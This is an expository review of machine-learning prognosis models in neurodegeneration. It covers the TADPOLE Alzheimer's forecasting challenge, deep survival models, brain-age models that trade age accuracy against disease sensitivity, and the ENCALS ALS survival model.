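The classifiers trained on diagnosed patients learned to recognise disease, and researchers tried them on forecasting afterwards. The TADPOLE challenge, which closed to entries in 2017, required forecasts from the start. Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues (2020), in *The Alzheimer's Disease Prediction Of Longitudinal Evolution (TADPOLE) Challenge*, compared 92 algorithms from 33 teams. Each algorithm forecast the condition of people in ADNI for every month of the next five years, before the measurements used to test the forecasts had been taken.

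### How the competition worked

The organisers gave the teams the records of 1,667 ADNI participants for training and asked for forecasts for the 896 who were expected to stay in the study. Entries closed on 15 November 2017, and by April 2019 ADNI had re-examined 219 of the 896 (Marinescu, Oxtoby and colleagues, 2020, *TADPOLE Challenge*). The follow-up lasted about 1.4 years, so the published results test only the first part of the five-year forecasts. Since nobody knew the outcomes when entries closed, no team could tune its model to the test patients, a practice that had inflated the results of several Parkinson's studies.

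Teams forecast each person's diagnosis, cognitive score and ventricle volume. For diagnosis, they gave the probabilities that the person would be cognitively normal, have MCI or have Alzheimer's disease. The cognitive score came from ADAS-Cog13, a set of memory, language and other tasks on which a higher score is worse. The ventricles are fluid-filled spaces that expand as the brain around them shrinks, and teams forecast their volume as a percentage of the volume inside the skull. The organisers chose these targets to help drug trials recruit people at an early stage who would get worse within one to five years.

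They scored the diagnosis forecasts mainly by the multiclass AUC, which averages the AUCs for telling apart each pair of classes:

MAUC = [A(normal, MCI) + A(normal, Alzheimer's) + A(MCI, Alzheimer's)] / 3

A second measure, balanced accuracy, averages sensitivity and specificity over the three classes. *TADPOLE Challenge* (2018), the design paper, explains that neither measure depends on how many people are in each class, and that balanced accuracy uses only the most likely class and ignores the probabilities. For test scores and ventricles, the main measure was mean absolute error, the average distance between forecast and result.

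The organisers also ran simple benchmarks. One used each person's last known diagnosis, score and volume as the forecast. Another was a mixed-effects model, which fits an average trend with age and allows each person's trend to differ from it.

| Forecast | Best entry | Best benchmark | Last visit repeated | Best random guess | Mean of all entries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis (multiclass AUC, higher is better) | 0.931 | 0.846 | 0.774 | 0.800 | 0.920 |
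| Ventricles (error, % of skull volume) | 0.41 | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.46 | 0.48 |
| ADAS-Cog13 (error, points) | 4.70 | 4.19 | 7.05 | 4.52 | 3.75 |

Team Frog, from the drug company Genentech, made the best diagnosis forecasts. It used gradient boosting, which builds many small decision trees in sequence, each correcting the errors of those before it. People in ADNI have different numbers of visits, so Frog reduced every history to a list of the same length, containing the latest, highest and lowest values of each measurement, its most recent change, and the time since each of these. *Cross‐Dataset Evaluation of Dementia Longitudinal Progression Prediction Models*, a later comparison of five algorithms, describes this step as unique to Frog.

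The shorter paper suggests that the best entries correctly diagnosed more than half of the people a benchmark SVM had misdiagnosed. This misreads the AUC, which measures how many pairs of people are ordered correctly, not how many people are diagnosed correctly. Balanced accuracy is closer to what Marinescu and colleagues meant. It rose from 0.764 for the SVM to 0.849 for Frog, so Frog fell short of a perfect score by a little over a third less than the SVM did.

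EMC1, a team that included Bron and Klein, made the best ventricle forecast. The team estimated how far each person's disease had advanced and how fast it was progressing, then modelled how the ventricles change with age and disease stage. No team's ADAS-Cog13 forecast beat the best random guess.

### What "random guessing" meant

The random guesses on ADAS-Cog13 contained quite a lot of information. The organisers took each person's last known score and added a random number between 0 and 7. They made 62 complete sets of forecasts in this way and kept the best result. (This is the version in the appendix. The main text mentions 100 sets and Gaussian noise, but noise with no upward drift could hardly have cut the error from 7.05 points, for the repeated last score, to 4.52.)

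Adding between 0 and 7 points predicts an average decline of 3.5 points. Since most of the teams' models forecast scores that were too low, this added decline probably explains most of the random guesses' success. Picking the best of 62 sets of guesses also helps, but it should reduce the error by only about a third of a point in a sample of about 200 people, which is still more than the gap between the best random guess and the best entry. The teams' models did contain information, since repeating the last score ranked only 41st of 56 on this target. But even the best of them, with access to scans, spinal fluid results and genes, could not clearly beat the patient's last score plus a rough allowance for decline.

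For diagnosis, the organisers let people convert at random, at the rates seen in ADNI's past data. Frog beat these guesses easily.

### Why a diagnosis is easier to forecast than a decline

Most people keep the same diagnosis over 1.4 years. Of the 213 people with a diagnosis at follow-up, 18 had moved to a worse class, nine from normal to MCI and nine from MCI to Alzheimer's disease. If these had been the only changes, repeating the last diagnosis would have had a balanced accuracy of about 0.91, but it scored 0.792. The difference presumably comes from people who went back from MCI to normal, whom the organisers did not count as converters, and from earlier diagnoses that were missing or out of date.

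Even so, most of the accuracy in forecasting diagnoses comes from knowing a person's current condition. Team Threedays came second with a multiclass AUC of 0.921, and the difference from Frog could easily be chance. Threedays used no scans, only background details, the last diagnosis, cognitive tests and the APOE gene. Teams that used a single visit for each person reached 0.905, so earlier visits added little. In Frog's own analysis, MRI appeared to matter more in its models for longer forecasts.

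The multiclass AUC is also high because it averages over pairs of diagnoses, and one pair is easy to separate. Someone who is normal today is very unlikely to have Alzheimer's disease in 18 months. If the AUC for that pair were 0.99 and the other two were 0.90, the average would be 0.93. Frog's 0.931 is therefore consistent with the AUCs of about 0.75 in studies that predict which people with MCI will progress, because those studies leave out the easy comparisons. Marinescu and colleagues consider their task harder than most earlier ones, and point out that the best algorithm in a previous competition scored only 0.78 at identifying current diagnoses. But entrants in that competition worked from MRI scans, whereas Frog had each person's previous diagnosis.

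A diagnostic class also leaves out any change that happens within it. Suppose MCI covers 15 points on some cognitive scale, patients are spread evenly across that range, and every one of them gets worse by exactly 3 points. A fifth of them will cross the line into dementia, so their diagnoses will change and the others' will not, although everyone declined by the same amount. A model could forecast the crossings perfectly by finding the people who are already within 3 points of the line, without learning anything about who declines faster. Real diagnoses also depend on how well people manage at home, but the same problem occurs wherever researchers divide a gradual process into stages.

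Forecasting the ADAS-Cog13 score requires predicting the size of the change in a noisy measurement. Marinescu and colleagues cite research showing that the score is unreliable from one visit to the next, and they suggest that practice and differences in how staff give the tests may contribute. Suppose a person's score varies around its true level with a standard deviation of 4 points. A model that knew everyone's true future level would still be wrong by 3.2 points on average. The difference between two visits would have a standard deviation of 5.7 points from noise alone, enough to obscure a real decline of 3 points. Measurements of ventricle volume vary with the scanner, but tiredness and practice do not affect them.

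The main scores also did not measure how well teams estimated their own uncertainty. Each team gave a range that should have contained the true ADAS-Cog13 score half the time. Frog's coverage was off by 44 percentage points, so its ranges contained either about 6% or about 94% of the true scores. This error did not count in the ranking, and Frog came first overall. A family using a forecast to plan care would need to know how far to trust it, and Marinescu and colleagues urge future studies to use measures that account for these ranges.

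### Nine people who were cognitively normal

TADPOLE's forecasts for people who were still cognitively normal come closest to the 60-year-old's question. Only nine of these people were known to have developed MCI by the follow-up. A model that identified seven of the nine would have a sensitivity of 78%, with a 95% confidence interval from 40% to 97%. The outcome was also MCI rather than dementia, and the participants who were normal at follow-up were 78 years old on average.

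The training data had the same problem. Of 508 people who were normal when they entered the dataset, 18 (3.5%) progressed within 1.4 years, compared with 117 of 841 people with MCI (13.9%). At the 3.5% rate, researchers would have to follow about 2,900 normal people for 1.4 years to see 100 conversions.

With so few conversions, ignoring them barely lowers a model's score. Team Sunshine submitted two versions of its forecasts, one of which assumed that nobody who was normal or already had Alzheimer's disease would change class. That version had the higher balanced accuracy (0.816 against 0.771) and the higher multiclass AUC. The entry with the best balanced accuracy, ARAMIS-Pascal at 0.850, also assumed that normal people would stay normal, so it could not have predicted a change of diagnosis for any healthy person. TADPOLE's diagnosis scores are therefore good evidence that models can forecast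 the classes of a mixed group of older volunteers over a short period, but almost no evidence that they can predict disease before symptoms appear.

Researchers can find more conversions among people whose genes make Alzheimer's disease very likely. *Multi-dimensional attention framework for personalised Alzheimer's disease progression prediction* adapted models trained on the TADPOLE data to a cohort of people with Down syndrome and another of families with inherited Alzheimer's disease. The unaffected participants were 45 years old on average in the first cohort and 39 in the second. The paper still measured success by multiclass AUC, so it is again unclear how much of the score comes from separating people who are already ill.

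### Are cognitive tests poor endpoints?

Marinescu and colleagues conclude that the ADAS-Cog13 results call into question the use of cognitive scores for selecting trial participants and as a trial's primary endpoint, the main outcome used to judge a drug. They note that trials often use a change of 4 points to decide whether a patient has responded to treatment. All the submitted forecasts had average errors above 4 points.

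The argument is reasonable for selecting participants, but not for choosing endpoints. If nobody can forecast a person's score to within 4 points, a trial cannot reliably pick out the individuals whose scores will fall. To measure a drug's effect, however, a trial compares the averages of two groups. If individual changes have a standard deviation of 7 points and there are 500 people in each group, the difference between the averages has a standard error of 0.44. A drug effect of 1.5 points would be clearly detectable, even if every individual's change were unpredictable. Noisier endpoints do require larger and more expensive trials, but a more predictable endpoint such as ventricle volume is not automatically better, because it does not directly measure the memory loss that patients care about.

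The models may also have been inadequate. Most of them predicted scores that were too low, possibly because the test participants were older than the people in the training data. The mixed-effects benchmark, which used little more than age and past scores, had an error of 4.19, lower than any team's. The mean of all the forecasts had an even lower error of 3.75.

Both results are weaker than they look. The organisers found the 4.19 version of the benchmark only during the evaluation, and the version they had given the teams had an error of 4.75. The median of all the forecasts had an error of 5.12, so the mean probably did well partly because a few extremely high forecasts offset the general underestimation. When the organisers checked the methods on patients from a completed drug trial, the error was 6.39 for the median, 7.45 for the mean and 10.09 for the mixed-effects model, which did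 worse than repeating the last score (8.88). That check was rough because they gave each new patient the forecast of the most similar TADPOLE participant.

The short follow-up is a better explanation, which Marinescu and colleagues accept as possible. Decline adds up over the years, while the noise in a single test stays about the same size. Later work on the AD Course Map model used longer periods. *AD Course Map charts Alzheimer's disease progression* tested forecasts three or four years ahead in people with MCI and amyloid in their brains. *Forecasting individual progression trajectories in Alzheimer's disease* evaluated the model on more than 4,600 patients from four continents. It also simulated trials that recruited only people the model predicted would get worse, and these trials needed 38% to 50% fewer participants. TADPOLE therefore shows that the methods of 2017 could not forecast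 one person's ADAS-Cog13 score about 18 months ahead, but not that cognitive scores are bad endpoints.

### Forecasting when people convert

Some TADPOLE teams used time-to-event models. GlassFrog estimated the rates at which people move between normal cognition, MCI and Alzheimer's disease, allowing for errors in past diagnoses. Its diagnosis forecasts had a multiclass AUC of 0.902.

*Differences in cohort study data affect external validation of artificial intelligence models* describes a time-to-event model trained on ADNI to predict a dementia diagnosis. Its C-index fell only slightly, from 0.83 in ADNI to 0.81 in AddNeuroMed, a separate cohort, and its AUC stayed near 0.8 for diagnoses up to six years away. But only 30 of the 244 people in AddNeuroMed were diagnosed with Alzheimer's disease, and the sample included both people with normal cognition and people with MCI.

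In *Investigating Trustworthiness of Nonparametric Deep Survival Models for Alzheimer's Disease Progression Analysis*, Thrasher, Kotlowski and colleagues (2026) used far more data, taken from the records of the National Alzheimer's Coordinating Center, which cover about 55,000 people seen at specialist research centres. The event was a change from any other state, including MCI, to a clinical diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease, with time measured from the first visit. Because diagnoses sometimes reverse, the researchers took the last one as correct and censored anyone whose diagnosis had been withdrawn.

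They trained five neural networks, each of which divides the follow-up into ten intervals and gives a person with measurements x a probability pₖ(x) that the event will fall in interval k. Adding these up gives the risk of diagnosis by interval t:

F(t | x) = p₁(x) + p₂(x) + … + pₜ(x)

All five networks had a time-dependent C-index of about 0.86, meaning that in about 86% of comparable pairs, the person diagnosed first had the higher predicted risk at the time of that diagnosis. The integrated Brier score, which averages the squared error of the predicted probabilities over the follow-up, was between 0.089 and 0.097. A perfect score is zero, but the score depends heavily on how common the event is. For example, if 10% of people converted, predicting 10% for everyone would score 0.09.

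To measure calibration, Thrasher and colleagues compared the average predicted survival curve with the Kaplan–Meier curve for the whole group. The divergence between the two was 0.56 to 0.60, where zero is a perfect match. The researchers describe the models as calibrated for the overall population. This is a weak form of calibration, because errors in opposite directions cancel. If half of a group has a 10% risk and the other half 30%, a model that swaps the two gets the average right and every individual wrong. The choice of loss function made a small difference. The network with the highest C-index (0.865) had the worst calibration, and the two trained with a loss designed to improve calibration had the best calibration and slightly lower C-indices.

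The averages also hide differences between racial groups. The C-index differed by 15 to 19 percentage points between the groups for which the models worked best and worst. For the network with the best ranking, leaving race out of the inputs cut the gap from 17 points to 9 without worsening the overall ranking.

A model of this kind estimates when a diagnosis will come, which is much closer to what the 60-year-old wants to know. However, it treats anyone without a diagnosis at their last visit as censored, including those who then died, so the predicted risks will tend to be too high for the reason that Du and colleagues gave. The most important inputs in all five networks were age, ratings of memory, orientation and judgement, and the total score on a standard dementia scale. Apart from age, these measure symptoms that people already have. Nearly all of them would be normal in a healthy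 60-year-old, so some researchers have turned to blood proteins that change before symptoms start.

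## Brain-age models: better age prediction, weaker detection of disease

Models trained on diagnoses reproduce the errors and delays in those diagnoses. A brain-age model avoids this by training on age instead. Researchers train it to estimate age from the brain scans of healthy volunteers, then apply it to a new person's scan and subtract her actual age from the estimate. The difference is the brain-age gap. If the model estimates an age of 66 for a 60-year-old, her gap is +6 years, which researchers commonly read as a sign of poor brain health.

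Age is an attractive training label because it is accurate and recorded for everyone, so researchers can train on tens of thousands of scans without waiting for anyone to fall ill. The resulting models can also estimate brain age in people who have no symptoms. *Ten Years of BrainAGE as a Neuroimaging Biomarker of Brain Aging* (Franke and Gaser, 2019) reviews early work with one such method, which researchers used to predict cognitive decline and conversion to Alzheimer's disease, among other things.

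Brain-age models are trained to minimize the error in estimated age, but the clinical objective is for the gap between estimated and actual age to be larger in people who have or will develop a disease than in people who stay well. These objectives partly agree, since random errors in estimated age add noise to the gap and make disease harder to detect. But a model that estimated everyone's age perfectly would give everyone a gap of zero, so the gap couldn't be used to detect disease.

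### Three models and 46,381 brain scans

Many researchers have assumed that models that predict age more accurately give more useful brain-age gaps. In *Brain-age models with lower age prediction accuracy have higher sensitivity for disease*, Schulz, Siegel and Ritter (2025) tested this assumption on MRI scans from 46,381 UK Biobank participants. They trained three models on scans from 27,538 people who had no diagnosis of a mental or neurological disorder before the scan or during follow-up.

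The simplest model was ridge regression, a linear model with about 1,400 parameters that used ready-made measurements, such as the volume of a brain region or the thickness of the cortex. The other two were neural networks that used the whole image. The 3D ResNet-50, a convolutional network with 46.2 million parameters, builds its features from neighbouring points in the scan. The SWIN transformer, with 10.1 million parameters, divides the scan into patches and combines information across them. Siegel, Kainmueller and colleagues (2025), in *Do Transformers and CNNs Learn Different Concepts of Brain Age?*, report average errors of 2.66 years for the ResNet and 2.67 for the SWIN transformer on the same collection of scans. Ridge regression was less accurate than either.

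Schulz and colleagues then calculated the gaps of people who had received a diagnosis before their scan. They matched these patients with controls who were similar in age, sex, education, income, neighbourhood deprivation and genetic ancestry. The matched samples were 1,146 for depression, 1,007 for sleep disorders, 495 for alcohol dependency, 327 for epilepsy, 126 for bipolar disorder and 95 for Parkinson's disease. They also compared people with high and low fluid intelligence, with and without recent severe stress, and with more and less social support.

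Brain-age models tend to overestimate young people's ages and underestimate old people's. To correct for this, the researchers fitted a straight line relating the raw gap to actual age and kept only each person's distance from the line. They measured the separation between patients and controls by Cohen's d:

d = (mean gap of patients − mean gap of controls) / standard deviation of the gap

Ridge regression estimated age least accurately of the three models but gave the largest values of d. In their companion study, Siegel and colleagues describe the networks' effects as small for epilepsy and small to medium for Parkinson's disease, alcohol use disorder and bipolar disorder. By convention, a d of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. If the gaps follow a normal distribution, these values correspond to AUCs of 0.56 and 0.64. At best, therefore, a network trained without any scans from Parkinson's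 patients separated patients from controls about as well as Dadu and colleagues' dedicated Parkinson's classifier, which had an AUC of 0.63.

Schulz and colleagues tried the usual ways of improving a network: training it on more people, training it for longer, and picking the most accurate of several training runs. Each improved age estimates but reduced the effect size of the brain-age gap for depression. They focused on depression because it was their largest group of patients, but most of the other conditions showed a similar pattern.

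The comparison between ridge regression and the networks is weakened because the models differed in their inputs as well as their complexity. Ridge regression may have detected disease better because someone had already extracted sensible measurements for it. Lower accuracy in predicting age is also not enough by itself to improve disease detection. Siegel and colleagues also trained a simpler kind of transformer with an average error of 3.02 years, and its gaps were no better or worse at detecting disease than those of the more accurate networks.

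### Constraining the model beyond the best age estimate

A second experiment avoided this weakness by changing only one setting of the ridge model. Ridge regression chooses the weights w and the constant b that minimise

Σ (age − b − w·x)² + α‖w‖²

where x is a person's list of measurements. The second term penalises large weights, like the penalty in Bron and colleagues' SVM, and α determines how strong the penalty is. Researchers normally choose the α that gives the most accurate ages. Schulz and colleagues deliberately went further, which is called over-regularisation. They used training samples of 5,000 people, drawn ten times, so that the effects of too little and too much penalty would both be visible.

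For every condition, raising the penalty α over some range made the age estimates worse but improved the separation between patients and controls. The separation often peaked at an intermediate penalty and then declined. Age estimates were best at an α of about 1,000, while separation was best at about 100,000 for most conditions.

The model tuned for age relied heavily on the volume of the pons (part of the brainstem), the contrast between grey and white matter in one region of the cortex, and the volume of fluid around the brain. The more constrained model relied more on total grey matter volume and other broad measures. Many brain disorders cause diffuse changes, which could explain why broad measures detected them better.

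This experiment is better evidence for the trade-off than the comparison of three models, but the benefit is probably somewhat overstated because the researchers chose the best penalty using the same patients in whom they measured its effect. Anyone who wanted to use an over-regularised model would have to choose the penalty, α, on one group of patients and confirm the result on another.

### Why minimising age error discards signs of disease

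Schulz and colleagues attribute the trade-off to how a model weights measurements. Accurate age estimates depend on measurements that change steadily over the years and vary little between people of the same age. A measurement that varies widely among 60-year-olds is a poor guide to whether someone is 60, so the model gives it less weight. But illness is one reason people of the same age differ, so training a model to predict age can remove the variation that a doctor would want to see.

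Suppose a model has only two measurements, A and B, each converted into years. Both equal a healthy person's true age on average. Among people of the same age, A has a standard deviation of 3 years and B of 6 years, and the two vary independently. A disease raises B by 6 years but leaves A unchanged. The most accurate combination weights each measurement by the inverse of its variance, 1/9 for A and 1/36 for B, so A gets four times as much weight as B.

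| Weight on A | Weight on B | Average age error in healthy people | Rise in patients' gap | Effect size d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 2.1 years | 1.2 years | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 2.7 years | 3.0 years | 0.89 |
| 0 | 1 | 4.8 years | 6.0 years | 1.00 |

The model that predicts age most accurately is the worst at detecting the disease. Giving the measurements equal weights increases the age error by about seven months but doubles the effect size.

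This example also suggests why a strong ridge penalty could help. With a weak penalty, the weights fully reflect how reliable each measurement is, so A gets much more weight than B. As α becomes very large, each weight depends mainly on how closely that measurement by itself varies with age. Both A and B rise with age, so their weights become closer to equal. All the weights also shrink, which pulls the estimated ages towards the average and makes them less accurate, but the correction for actual age removes most of the resulting distortion in the gap.

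Whether accuracy and sensitivity conflict depends on which measurement the disease affects. If the disease raised A by 6 years and left B unchanged, the most accurate model would also be the more sensitive one, with an effect size of 1.79 compared with 0.89 for the model with equal weights. There is no general reason to expect an inaccurate age model to detect disease well, and the best compromise will differ between diseases.

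Undiagnosed illness in the "healthy" training sample makes the problem worse. It adds to the variation in B among people of the same age, so the model gives B even less weight. If a tenth of the training volunteers had the disease, the weight on B would fall from 0.20 to 0.19 and the effect size from 0.45 to 0.42. This loss is small, but it would grow if the disease were more common or caused larger changes.

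Schulz and colleagues reduced this contamination by excluding people diagnosed after their scans, but they could not exclude people with undiagnosed disease. This is a particular problem with Alzheimer's disease because it has a long pre-symptomatic phase. Since undetected Alzheimer's damage also becomes more common with age, a model may learn to treat some of it as normal ageing.

### Earlier results and the parallel with epigenetic clocks

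Bashyam and colleagues reported in 2020 that convolutional networks were more useful for detecting disease if training stopped before their age estimates were as accurate as possible. Models with average errors of 3 to 6 years seemed to work best, according to *Benchmarking the generalizability of brain age models* (Jirsaraie, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2022). Jirsaraie's group then compared two published models in people aged 8 to 22. The model that was less accurate overall produced gaps between predicted and actual age that were more closely related to cognitive ability.

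Critics, including Hahn and colleagues, objected to Bashyam's "loose fitting". They argued that a half-trained network may use partly random features that happen to differ in patients, and that its brain-age gap would then have no clear meaning as a departure from normal ageing. Schulz and colleagues replied that their ridge models are fully trained, and that the penalty only limits how the models can combine measurements related to age.

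Jirsaraie, Gorelik and colleagues (2023), in *A systematic review of multimodal brain age studies*, examined whether accuracy was related to usefulness. Ten studies had compared the gaps from several models, 55 in total, with health, cognition or other characteristics. Accuracy was unrelated to the strength of these associations (β = −0.02, p = 0.73). The more accurate models did clearly worse in only one study. The review therefore does not support choosing a model by its age error, but it also does not show that less accurate models are generally better. Seven of the twenty studies used to compare accuracy had tested only their most accurate model for usefulness, so they could not have found a conflict between accuracy and usefulness.

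Epigenetic clocks, which estimate age from chemical marks on DNA, have a similar history. Schulz and colleagues cite a 2019 finding by Zhang and colleagues that a clock's link with the risk of death weakened as its age estimates became more accurate. Later clocks, including GrimAge and DunedinPACE, correlate less closely with age but predict dementia, frailty and death better than the older ones. Their developers no longer treated accurate age prediction as the only goal. This is a larger change than over-regularisation, which still trains the model to predict age but limits its accuracy.

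### Alzheimer's and Parkinson's disease

Parkinson's was the only neurodegenerative disease Schulz and colleagues tested; they did not include Alzheimer's. It also had the smallest sample of all their conditions. With 95 patients and 95 controls, an effect size of 0.4 would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.1 to 0.7. The error bars in the comparison of the three models show variation between training runs, not between samples of patients. The study is therefore good evidence about how training a model to predict age can go wrong, but weak evidence about how much this reduces sensitivity to Parkinson's.

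In Jirsaraie and colleagues' 2023 review, Alzheimer's disease and schizophrenia had the strongest associations with the brain-age gap. Models that used more measurements, which also tended to estimate age better, detected these two diseases better. The Alzheimer's results came from a single study, but they suggest that the trade-off may be weaker or reversed in a disease that causes extensive brain shrinkage.

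In the preprint *Aging as an active player in Alzheimer's Disease Classification*, Garcia Condado, Verdugo Recuero and colleagues (2025) varied the measurements instead of the penalty and found a trade-off in ADNI. They ranked ten brain volumes and six cognitive measures twice, once by how informative each was about age and once by how well it separated diagnostic groups. They then built a series of age models from each list, adding measurements from the top down. The models that began with the best indicators of age estimated age better but separated the diagnostic groups less well.

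Much of this difference came from the cognitive tests, which indicate little about a healthy person's age but a lot about dementia. Doctors also use such tests to diagnose dementia, which gives the tests an advantage in reproducing the diagnosis. The researchers trained the age models only on healthy people, which keeps the patients' diagnoses out of training but does not remove that advantage.

They also used the brain volumes alone to compare the gap with a classifier trained directly on the diagnostic groups. The AUCs were:

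| Groups compared | Brain-age gap | Direct classifier | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal cognition and Alzheimer's disease | 0.81 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Normal cognition and MCI | 0.63 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| MCI and Alzheimer's disease | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.76 |
| MCI that progressed within three years and MCI that did not | 0.67 | 0.58 | 0.63 |

Training on diagnosis works better than training on age when the target is an existing diagnosis of Alzheimer's disease. The brain-age gap was better than the direct classifier at forecasting progression from MCI, which is closer to the clinical objective, but only 98 people progressed, and the direct classifier's result varied a lot between test samples. After the researchers added measurements of cortical thickness, the direct classifier outperformed the gap on this task too. The added measurements contained information about progression that was missing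 from the age model's output.

### From group differences to one person's future

Like the ARC score, the brain-age gap can differ between groups without predicting whether any one person will fall ill. In *Compositional Brain Age Profiles Reveal Disease-Related Neuroimaging Patterns*, Wang, Xiao and Peng (2026) measured gaps in UK Biobank participants who were diagnosed only after their scan. People later diagnosed with dementia had gaps 0.85 standard deviations larger than the reference group's, after adjustment for age, sex and scanning centre. The difference was 0.89 among the 77 people diagnosed more than two years after the scan. For people later diagnosed with Parkinson's disease, the difference was 0.68, based on only 47 cases.

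These are large differences for people without a diagnosis. But suppose that 10 in 1,000 people of the same age will develop dementia over the next few years, and that a doctor flags anyone whose gap is larger than that of 90% of healthy people. If the gaps are normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, she will flag about 3 of the 10 future patients and 99 of the other 990, so only about 3% of the people she flags will develop dementia in that time.

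The brain-age gap is also only modestly informative in people who already have memory complaints. 2 Minute Medicine summarises a study of 799 patients in Amsterdam with subjective cognitive decline or MCI, of whom 235 (29%) progressed to dementia over a median follow-up of 3.2 years. Each additional year of brain-age gap was associated with a 6% higher rate of progression. A gap of +5 years would therefore raise the rate by about a third, increasing a 29% risk to roughly 37%. A doctor might take that into account, but it would rarely determine their decision.

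Simpler measurements may work as well as brain-age models. *Prediction of brain age using structural magnetic resonance imaging* compared six publicly available brain-age packages and found that they separated clinical groups and predicted conversion modestly well. Grey matter volume, adjusted for head size, performed about as well as the packages. This is consistent with Schulz and colleagues' finding that their more disease-sensitive model relied heavily on total grey matter.

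A positive gap also may not mean that a brain is ageing quickly. A single scan cannot distinguish a brain that has shrunk from one that has always been small. Vidal-Piñeiro and colleagues (2021) compared repeated scans of the same people and found that the gap did not reflect faster brain ageing and was more closely related to birth weight and genetic factors than to change over time. If our 60-year-old had a gap of +6 years, she might therefore have had an "older" brain at 30 as well.

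### Replacing the gap with a profile

Two people can have the same gap for different reasons, one because of a thin cortex and the other because of damaged white matter. Wang and colleagues tried to recover this information with a model that uses 3,630 measurements from several types of MRI. The model sorts the regional measurements into ten overlapping groups, guided by written descriptions of what each one measures, and puts 26 whole-brain measurements in a separate group. A small network reduces each group to one number, and another network estimates the person's age from the eleven numbers, which make up the person's profile.

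The model's average age error was about 2.8 years, close to that of Schulz and colleagues' networks. To test whether the profile contained useful information beyond the gap, the researchers used classifiers to distinguish one disease from another based on the profile and the person's gap, age, sex and scanning centre. Two of the four main comparisons are below.

| Information added | Later dementia against later stroke (AUC) | Existing multiple sclerosis against migraine (AUC) |
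|---|---|---|
| None | 0.613 | 0.709 |
| Eleven numbers from an age model without separate groups | 0.613 | 0.711 |
| Eleven main patterns of variation in the scans, found without using age | 0.659 | 0.739 |
| Eleven-part profile | 0.673 | 0.759 |
| Profile and main patterns together | 0.703 | 0.787 |

Adding an ordinary age model's eleven internal numbers to the brain-age gap barely improved disease detection, while adding eleven numbers calculated without using age improved it a fair amount. This would be expected if training a model to predict age discards information about disease. Keeping the groups of measurements separate preserved some of that information, although the differences between the methods may not be statistically reliable. Twenty-two patterns found without using age distinguished dementia from stroke as well as the profile did, with an AUC of 0.676.

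The profile also helped when the patients compared had almost the same age and brain-age gap. For dementia against stroke, the AUC rose from 0.506 to 0.606. But there were only 51 to 53 matched pairs of patients, and the confidence interval included zero improvement in at least one of three training runs. For many other pairs of diseases, the change in AUC was close to zero or negative.

None of these comparisons tested whether the profile is better than the gap at detecting disease in people who might be healthy. Distinguishing future dementia from future stroke is a different task from predicting who will develop either, and Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their results cannot establish performance in screening or in predicting individual risk. The participants also all came from UK Biobank.

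*Reconsidering Brain Age*, a preprint, argues for changing the target instead. Its analysis of repeated scans found that a single measurement of the hippocampus was more sensitive than the brain-age gap to neurodegeneration related to tau. It proposes training models to predict how individuals differ in their rate of change. This requires at least two scans of each person, far enough apart for the change to exceed the measurement error. Some blood-test clocks predict the time until symptoms begin, which is even closer to the 60-year-old's question.

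## Survival prediction in amyotrophic lateral sclerosis

In amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), researchers train models to predict how long patients are likely to live. Patients ask about this directly, whereas brain age matters to doctors only as a clue to disease. Some patients die within months of the first weakness and others live for more than ten years, so the average is of little use for predicting how long any one patient will live.

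### The ENCALS model

The usual benchmark is the survival model of the European Network for the Cure of ALS (ENCALS). Westeneng, Debray and colleagues built it from the records of 11,475 patients at 14 specialist centres in nine European countries (*Prognosis for patients with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis*, 2018). The model estimates the time from first symptoms until the patient dies, has a tracheostomy (a breathing tube through the neck), or needs non-invasive ventilation (a breathing machine connected to a mask) for more than 23 hours a day. During the study, 77% of patients reached one of these endpoints.

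The researchers considered 16 possible predictors, all available around the time of diagnosis. They drew 10,000 random samples from the records of 1,936 Dutch patients, discarded the least useful predictors in each sample, and kept the eight that remained in more than 70% of samples. They excluded sex, smoking and body mass index before the illness, among others.

The strongest predictor is the progression rate. Doctors calculate it from the ALSFRS-R, a twelve-item questionnaire on functions such as speech, handwriting, walking and breathing, with a maximum score of 48. They subtract the patient's score from 48 and divide by the number of months since the first symptoms. A patient who scores 38 after ten months has lost an average of one point a month.

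The table shows the hazard ratio for each predictor considered alone. A hazard ratio is the rate of reaching the endpoint in one group divided by the rate in another. For the four continuous predictors, the ratio compares a patient at the upper quartile with one at the lower quartile.

| Predictor | Comparison | Hazard ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Progression rate | 1.1 against 0.3 points a month | 3.05 |
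| Delay from first symptoms to diagnosis | 17.6 against 6.3 months | 0.48 |
| Age at first symptoms | 71 against 55 years | 1.28 |
| Forced vital capacity (air breathed out after a full breath) | 103% against 69% of normal | 0.76 |
| Illness began with speech or swallowing | Yes against no | 1.71 |
| "Definite" ALS under the diagnostic criteria | Yes against "probable" or "possible" | 1.47 |
| Frontotemporal dementia | Yes against no | 1.34 |
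| Mutation in the C9orf72 gene | Yes against no | 1.45 |

A long delay before diagnosis predicts longer survival, mainly because patients whose disease progresses slowly take longer to reach a specialist. Part of the association is automatic, since someone diagnosed two years after her first symptoms has already survived for two years. Westeneng and colleagues repeated the analysis with time counted from diagnosis and reported similar results.

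They also divided the patients into five equal groups by predicted survival.

| Group | Predicted median time from first symptoms | Observed median |
|---|---|---|
| Very short | 17.7 months | 16.5 months |
| Short | 25.3 months | 25.2 months |
| Intermediate | 32.2 months | 32.8 months |
| Long | 43.7 months | 44.6 months |
| Very long | 91.0 months | 85.6 months |

The medians are close, but survival varies a lot within each group. A patient in the "very short" group has a 2% chance of reaching five years. Among 25 randomly selected patients, the model gave six at least a 75% chance of reaching the endpoint before the overall median of 34.7 months, and eight at least a 75% chance of reaching it later. For the other eleven, neither probability reached 75%.

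### Testing the model at each centre

Westeneng and colleagues cross-validated the model by testing it on each of the 14 centres after fitting it to the other 13. The C-index averaged 0.78 and ranged from 0.74 in Hannover to 0.83 in Ulm. The calibration slope averaged 1.01, where 1 is ideal and a lower value means that the predictions are too extreme.

These results are more consistent than those of the dementia classifiers, some of which performed much worse outside their research cohort. The test was slightly easier than one on entirely new data, because the Dutch patients used to choose the predictors also formed one of the 14 test groups. The centres were also all European. ALS News Today's *AI model helps predict ALS mortality using clinical metrics* reports that a newer model, which also uses laboratory results, was slightly more accurate than ENCALS in some analyses but harder to use.

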